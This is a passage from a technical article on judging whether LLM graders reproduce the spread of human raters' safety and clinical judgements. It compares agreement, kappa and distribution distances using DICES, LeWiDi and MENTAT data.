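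The loss is greatest if the evaluator investigates every answer that anyone flags. If the evaluator requires two flags out of three, even the all-human panel would catch such an answer only 10% of the time, and the panel with the model 4%. A majority rule therefore discards most of what the dissenting clinician knows, even without the model. To keep that information, an evaluator can add the model to the panel without removing anyone, and investigate any answer that gets at least one flag.

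Passing a replacement test therefore shows that a model preserves what the panel members have in common. It doesn't show that the model has an expert's ability to notice what colleagues miss, and the test can't detect errors that the model and the experts share.

Testing within groups of raters can reveal some failures that a pooled test misses. Omar and colleagues tested models this way on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people of different backgrounds rated for safety. With their best prompts, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters. The test is harder to pass in a smaller group, so these failures don't prove that the models represent Latinx raters worse than others.

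## Over a hundred safety raters per conversation: comparing whole distributions

A substitution test shows whether a model's grades fit in with a panel's, but not whether repeated runs of the model would split between grades in the same proportions as the panel. Checking that takes many ratings of each item. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people rate the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and kept the ratings of 104. With that many raters, the share who rate a conversation unsafe is fairly precise, and an evaluator can compare it with the share of a model's runs that rate it unsafe. Kappa-type coefficients and intraclass correlations (ICCs) are unsuitable for this comparison because they are higher for a model that gives an item the same grade on every run.

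### Who rated the conversations

In each conversation, someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply within five turns. The raters, all from the US, answered 16 safety questions. A "yes" to any question made the overall rating "unsafe", and an "unsure" without any "yes" made it "unsure". Just over 60% of the overall ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. A companion set, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations. Its 173 raters came from India and the US, and each rated only some of the conversations.

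Which group of raters agreed most depends on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but the average share choosing the most popular answer was largest among White raters. The prevalence effect could explain this difference if the reliability measure corrects for chance.

The researchers recruited lay raters for DICES, balancing them by age, gender and ethnicity. Separately, they had a trust-and-safety expert label each conversation and five others check the label. The raters' majority vote differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. On 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and on 4% the reverse. If the experts called half the conversations unsafe, as the sampling plan suggests, the majority called 24% unsafe, and kappa between the two is only 0.32. DICES is useful for studying how to compare distributions, but a model that matched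 it perfectly would reproduce lay opinion and often contradict the specialists.

### Why agreement favours a model with no spread

Let *pₖ* be the share of the panel that gives an item grade *k*, and *qₖ* the share of the model's runs that do. A randomly chosen panel member and a randomly chosen run agree with probability

Σ *pₖqₖ*

This is an average of the panel's shares, weighted by how often the model uses each grade. An average can't exceed its largest component, so agreement is highest when the model always gives the panel's most common grade. In the invented table, the five clinicians split 40/20/40 between safe, borderline and unsafe on the reply to the user who self-harms. A model that split its runs the same way would agree with a clinician 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 36% of the time, while one that always called the reply safe would agree 40% of the time.

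Correcting for chance doesn't remove the problem, because chance agreement depends only on how often the model uses each grade overall. Suppose that 70% of raters would flag any conversation in one quarter of a large set, and 10% would flag any of the others. Two models each flag 25% of the time overall, so both have a chance agreement of 0.625:

- The first flags each conversation at exactly the raters' rate. It agrees with a rater 76% of the time, and kappa is 0.36.
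- The second always flags the first quarter and never flags anything else. It agrees with a rater 85% of the time, and kappa is 0.60.

Squared error also favours a single grade, but the best one is the panel's mean instead of its mode. If the panel's grades for an item have variance σ², a model that always reports their mean has an expected squared error of σ² against a random panel member. A model whose runs have the same mean and variance as the panel has an expected error of 2σ², because its own variation adds to the panel's. Random variation between the model's runs also lowers the ICC, which for two raters is roughly 2*c* / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *d*²), because it raises the model's variance *v*₂ without adding to the covariance *c*.

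### Subtracting the disagreement within each group

The repair is to compare agreement between the panel and the model with agreement inside each of them. Two panel members agree with probability Σ *pₖ*², and two runs of the model with probability Σ *qₖ*². The average of these, minus the agreement between panel and model, is

(Σ *pₖ*² + Σ *qₖ*²) / 2 − Σ *pₖqₖ* = ½ Σ (*pₖ* − *qₖ*)²

The right-hand side is zero only if the two distributions match on every grade. With two grades, it is the squared difference between the model's and the panel's shares of ratings that flag the item. A model that always gives the modal grade still benefits from high agreement with the panel, but it is now penalized because its ratings agree with each other more than the panel members' ratings do.

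This version treats all disagreements alike. For ordered grades, we can replace agreement with the number of steps between grades. The measure becomes the average distance between a panel member and a run, minus half the average distance between two panel members, minus half the average distance between two runs. Twice this measure is called the energy distance. The measure itself equals the sum of squared gaps between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share at grade 1, the share at grade 2 or below, and so on.

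With squared steps, which weighted kappa often uses, the two variances cancel and only the squared difference between the panel's mean and the model's is left. A model that rated the self-harm reply borderline every time would match the clinicians' mean of 2 and get a perfect score, although four of the five clinicians chose a different rating.

### Other distances and proper scores

Researchers more often use other measures of the gap between two distributions. The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares for each grade, and total variation is half of that. The Wasserstein distance, which is for ordered grades, is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each movement is the share moved times the number of steps it moves.

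The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average *m*:

½ Σ *pₖ* log₂(*pₖ* / *mₖ*) + ½ Σ *qₖ* log₂(*qₖ* / *mₖ*)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no grade. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, so a divergence of 0.25 corresponds to a distance of 0.50.

Cross-entropy and the Brier score come from forecasting, and they score stated probabilities against the grades people actually give. Cross-entropy is −Σ *pₖ* log₂ *qₖ*. The Brier score sets the grade a person gave to 1 and the others to 0, then adds up the squared differences from the model's probabilities. Averaged over the panel, it comes to

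Σ (*pₖ* − *qₖ*)² + 1 − Σ *pₖ*²

Both are proper scores, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true proportions. They work even if each item has only one human grade, as long as there are many items. But neither reaches zero when people disagree, so a reader can't tell from the score alone how much of it comes from the model's errors.

The table applies these measures to the self-harm reply, on which the clinicians split 40/20/40. Higher is better in the agreement column, and lower is better in the other columns.

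| Model's shares: safe / borderline / unsafe | Agreement | ½ Σ (*p* − *q*)² | Half energy distance | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Cross-entropy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.61 | infinite | 1.60 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.40 | infinite | 1.20 |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
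| 40 / 20 / 40 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.52 | 0.64 |

Every measure except agreement ranks the matching model first. The two measures that take account of the order of the grades rank always saying "borderline", which is never more than one step from a clinician's grade, above always saying "safe". The Brier score and the Jensen–Shannon divergence give the higher rank to "safe", which two clinicians chose. Choosing between these two kinds of measure is the same as choosing between weighted and unweighted kappas.

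Cross-entropy is infinite for a model that gives no probability to a grade that someone used. Software usually avoids this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on that number. For the model that always outputs "borderline", replacing zeros with one in a thousand gives a cross-entropy of about 8, and one in a million gives about 16.

The shares *q* also depend on how the evaluator gets them. Besides running the model repeatedly or asking it to state probabilities, an evaluator can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible grade as it writes its answer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that using the mean of this distribution consistently gave better judgements than using the most probable grade. It also found that asking the model to reason before grading can collapse the spread, so an instruction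 meant to improve a judge may make it useless for showing disagreement.

### How many raters a comparison needs

Even a model that predicted a profession's true proportions exactly would rarely match a small panel. If the profession divides evenly on whether an answer is safe, three randomly chosen experts will all agree a quarter of the time, and the share of the panel rating it safe will be 0.5 away from the profession's. Otherwise they split two to one, and the share is off by 0.17. The average error is 0.25 with three raters, 0.19 with five, 0.12 with ten and 0.04 with 100.

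This sampling floor makes raw distances from small panels hard to interpret, and it also affects comparisons between groups within a large panel. After exclusions, DICES-350 has 13 multiracial raters and 25 White raters. On an evenly split conversation, the floor is 0.11 for the multiracial raters and 0.08 for the White raters, so a model that represented both groups equally well would look further from the multiracial raters.

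Estimating a distance can still take fewer ratings than estimating accuracy. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimates how many ratings are needed in total to compare two systems reproducibly. On DICES-350, the estimate is 1,000 for the Jensen–Shannon distance, 2,500 for the related Kullback–Leibler divergence and 5,000 for accuracy. Accuracy probably needs more because it relies on majority labels, which discard most of the information in the individual ratings.

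The squared-difference measure has a simple correction for the floor, which is to leave out each rater's agreement with themselves. Estimating the agreement between two panel members as the sum of the squared observed shares includes these self-pairs, which always agree. For the five clinicians' grades of the self-harm reply, that sum is 0.36. Without the self-pairs, only 2 of the 10 pairs agree, which gives 0.20. Fleiss' kappa already excludes self-pairs. The corrected measure is right on average for any panel of two or more, provided that the model hasn't seen the panel's grades, and the same correction applies to the model's runs.

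The corrected value can be negative for a single item. A model with shares of 40/20/40 gets (0.20 + 0.36)/2 − 0.36 = −0.08 on the self-harm reply. Negative values on some items balance positive ones on others, so the evaluator should average over items without setting negative values to zero.

The corrected measure can be estimated for the VERA-MH validation, where two clinicians gave the same grade 83.0% of the time and GPT-4o matched a clinician 82.8% of the time. Repeated runs of the study's judges had alphas of 0.92 to 0.98, which correspond to a raw agreement of roughly 94% to 99%. If GPT-4o was within that range, its distance from the clinicians' distribution is between (0.83 + 0.94)/2 − 0.828 = 0.06 and (0.83 + 0.99)/2 − 0.828 = 0.08. On an item with two plausible grades, that is a typical gap of about 24 to 28 percentage points between the share of runs and the share of clinicians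 who chose a given grade. A single clinician who always repeated the same grades would have a distance of (0.83 + 1)/2 − 0.83 = 0.085. GPT-4o therefore matches a clinician about as often as another clinician does, but its runs represent the spread of the clinicians' grades little better than one clinician would.

### Matching totals over all items proves little

Distances are most informative when they compare the panel and the model on each item separately. Suppose every rater flags the same half of a set of conversations, and a model flags the other half. Their overall histograms are identical, because both flagged 50%, even though the model disagreed with the raters on every conversation. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the distributions of models' and security experts' survey answers question by question.

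With only three ratings per item, comparing each item separately is very noisy. Elangovan and colleagues therefore propose a binned version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They group items by the median human grade, or by the most common one if the grades have no order. Within each group, they pool the human grades and the model grades separately and calculate the divergence between the two pools. They then average the divergences, weighted by group size. This would catch the model that flagged the wrong half. But as they acknowledge, it can still miss mismatches on individual items. If 40% of raters flag each item in one half of a group and none flag any in the other half, a model that swaps the two halves has a binned divergence of zero.

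The measure can also reverse the ranking of two judges. Elangovan and colleagues looked at 38 comparisons between answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each with at least three human preferences. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 61% of comparisons and Claude 3 Sonnet on 50%, yet Sonnet had the lower binned divergence, at 0.13 to GPT-4's 0.18. This may be partly because Sonnet's distribution was less noisy, since it came from 20 judgements per comparison and GPT-4's from only one. With 38 comparisons, the reversal could also be chance.

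They recommend the divergence as a supplement and want evaluators to report results separately for items on which people agree. A simulation shows that a random labeller can look as good as a person on a set with many disputed items. When two people disagree about an item with two possible labels, a third label chosen at random always matches one of them, so it can't lower the agreement. Only the undisputed items show the difference between a random labeller and a person.

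### What happened when researchers used these measures

The largest test of distribution measures is probably Learning with Disagreements, a competition for systems that predict how people's labels will vary. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, which used four datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. Earlier editions scored predictions by cross-entropy. After a study found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively, the organisers switched to Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for ordered scales.

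On the irony data, the best system had an average Manhattan distance of 0.42. Random predictions scored 0.69, and a baseline that predicted the same typical distribution for every item scored 0.52. The best system may have been fairly close to the best attainable result, even though its margin over that baseline looks small, because the items had only about five labels each. With so few labels, a system that predicted the exact share of people who would find a reply ironic would still be off by 0.375 on average for evenly split replies, and by 0.26 for replies that one person in five finds ironic.

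The three systems that did best overall predicted how each individual would label an item, then added up the predictions. Examples of a person's earlier labels helped the highest-ranked system a great deal, while demographic information hardly helped. The results are encouraging for an evaluator who wants to imitate a fixed panel with a record of past grades. They are little evidence of how well the systems would predict a new panel, because everyone in the test data had also appeared in the training data.

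Scores for 2025 and 2026 models on the DICES distributions are scarce, although *SimBench* (2025) includes DICES-990 in its benchmark of how well models simulate people's answers. Other tasks give some idea of what to expect. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared models with people who had labelled the emotions in short texts. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.56 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.30 for RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained on such labels. Greater general ability evidently doesn't ensure that a model will match the spread of people's answers.

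Divergences like these are easier to interpret next to the divergence between humans. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) measures this by repeatedly splitting its human annotators into two groups and comparing them. The average divergence between the groups was 0.35, while GPT-5's divergence from the humans was 0.47 and a randomised model's was 0.69. GPT-5's figure is therefore closer to the human one than to the random one. The comparison may favour GPT-5 slightly, because each half has fewer annotators than the whole group and is therefore noisier.

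A distance between distributions also assumes that the grades reflect the raters' views, but forced choices can distort them, as Guerdan and colleagues point out. Suppose that 30% of clinicians consider only "safe" defensible, 30% only "unsafe", and 40% would accept either. If those 40% tick "safe", the panel splits 70/30 between "safe" and "unsafe". A model that has the same views but ticks "unsafe" when either would do splits 30/70. Every distance in the table would indicate a serious mismatch, although the model and the clinicians find the same answers acceptable.

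Their remedy, asking raters to mark every defensible grade, changes which judge an evaluator would choose. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using their method. That figure is the worst case, so the usual loss may be much smaller. Still, asking for every defensible grade costs little if the evaluator is already paying experts to read the answers.

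### Psychiatrists whose disagreement stayed in the data

Expert datasets that keep disagreement are rare and much smaller than DICES. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) presents one called MENTAT, which includes 57 deliberately ambiguous questions about psychiatric triage and documentation, such as whether to admit someone involuntarily. Eight clinicians rated the validity of each question's five possible answers from 0 to 100. Krippendorff's alpha for individual questions ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8. The researchers kept every question, because dropping those with low agreement would have removed the ambiguity they wanted to capture.

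Eight clinicians produced 657 sets of ratings, an average of 11.5 per question. Some clinicians must therefore have rated the same question more than once, so the sampling floor is that of a panel of at most eight.

Lamparth and colleagues turn the ratings into probabilities with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each answer from how often clinicians rated it above another. This largely removes differences in how strictly clinicians rate, because only the order of each clinician's ratings counts. But it discards how close the ratings were. If every clinician gives one answer 80 and another 78, the first wins every comparison and gets nearly all the probability the two share, although the clinicians consider both valid. The probabilities are therefore not a panel distribution in the usual sense, and a model that split its choices evenly between two good answers would get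 a poor score.

The researchers suggest scoring models on these probabilities with cross-entropy or the Brier score. Their comparison uses accuracy because most commercial models don't provide the probabilities they assign. On diagnosis and treatment, where each question has one correct answer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models averaged 0.91 and 0.92. On triage and documentation, they averaged 0.48 and 0.46. These were mostly models from 2024, and the scores don't show whether the misses were reasonable second choices or dangerous ones. The Brier score would at least have penalised a model less for favouring a second choice that many clinicians preferred than for favouring an answer that none of them did.

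### Errors in the panel's spread

All these measures are open to the objection that a panel's spread includes mistakes, which a model shouldn't copy. If one rater in ten carelessly marks a stated lethal dose as safe, a model that calls it safe in one run out of ten gets a better distance score than a model that never does. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere disagreement from rater error, poor task design and bad items.

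DICES makes the problem worse by rating a conversation unsafe if a rater answers "yes" to any of 16 questions. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" to 1% of questions, and these slips were independent, 15% of the conversations the rater considered safe would be rated unsafe. Real slips probably cluster in a few careless raters, which would lower the figure, but some of the 33% of ratings that are unsafe are likely to be accidents.

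Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Speed is a reasonable warning sign, but removing raters for identical labels is riskier because such labels can reflect a firm standard. The psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study who gave 92% of answers a 2 on boundaries had a considered reason, and a slightly stricter filter would have removed those grades.

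For MENTAT, one expert identified answers that were objectively wrong, such as incorrect billing codes, and set their probability to zero. Most of these already had a probability of 0.2 or less, so the change was usually modest. This works well for facts that anyone can check, but for contested clinical judgements it would let one person overrule the panel.

Evaluators can use repeat grading to estimate how much the errors matter. Suppose it shows that raters choose the opposite of their considered grade 10% of the time. If a share *t* of people would flag an answer after careful thought, the expected share who actually flag it is 0.9*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*). An even split stays even and 40% becomes 42%, but 0% becomes 10%. Errors therefore distort the ratings most on items where the panel is nearly unanimous, and an evaluator should ask the dissenters on those items for their reasons before scoring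 a model.
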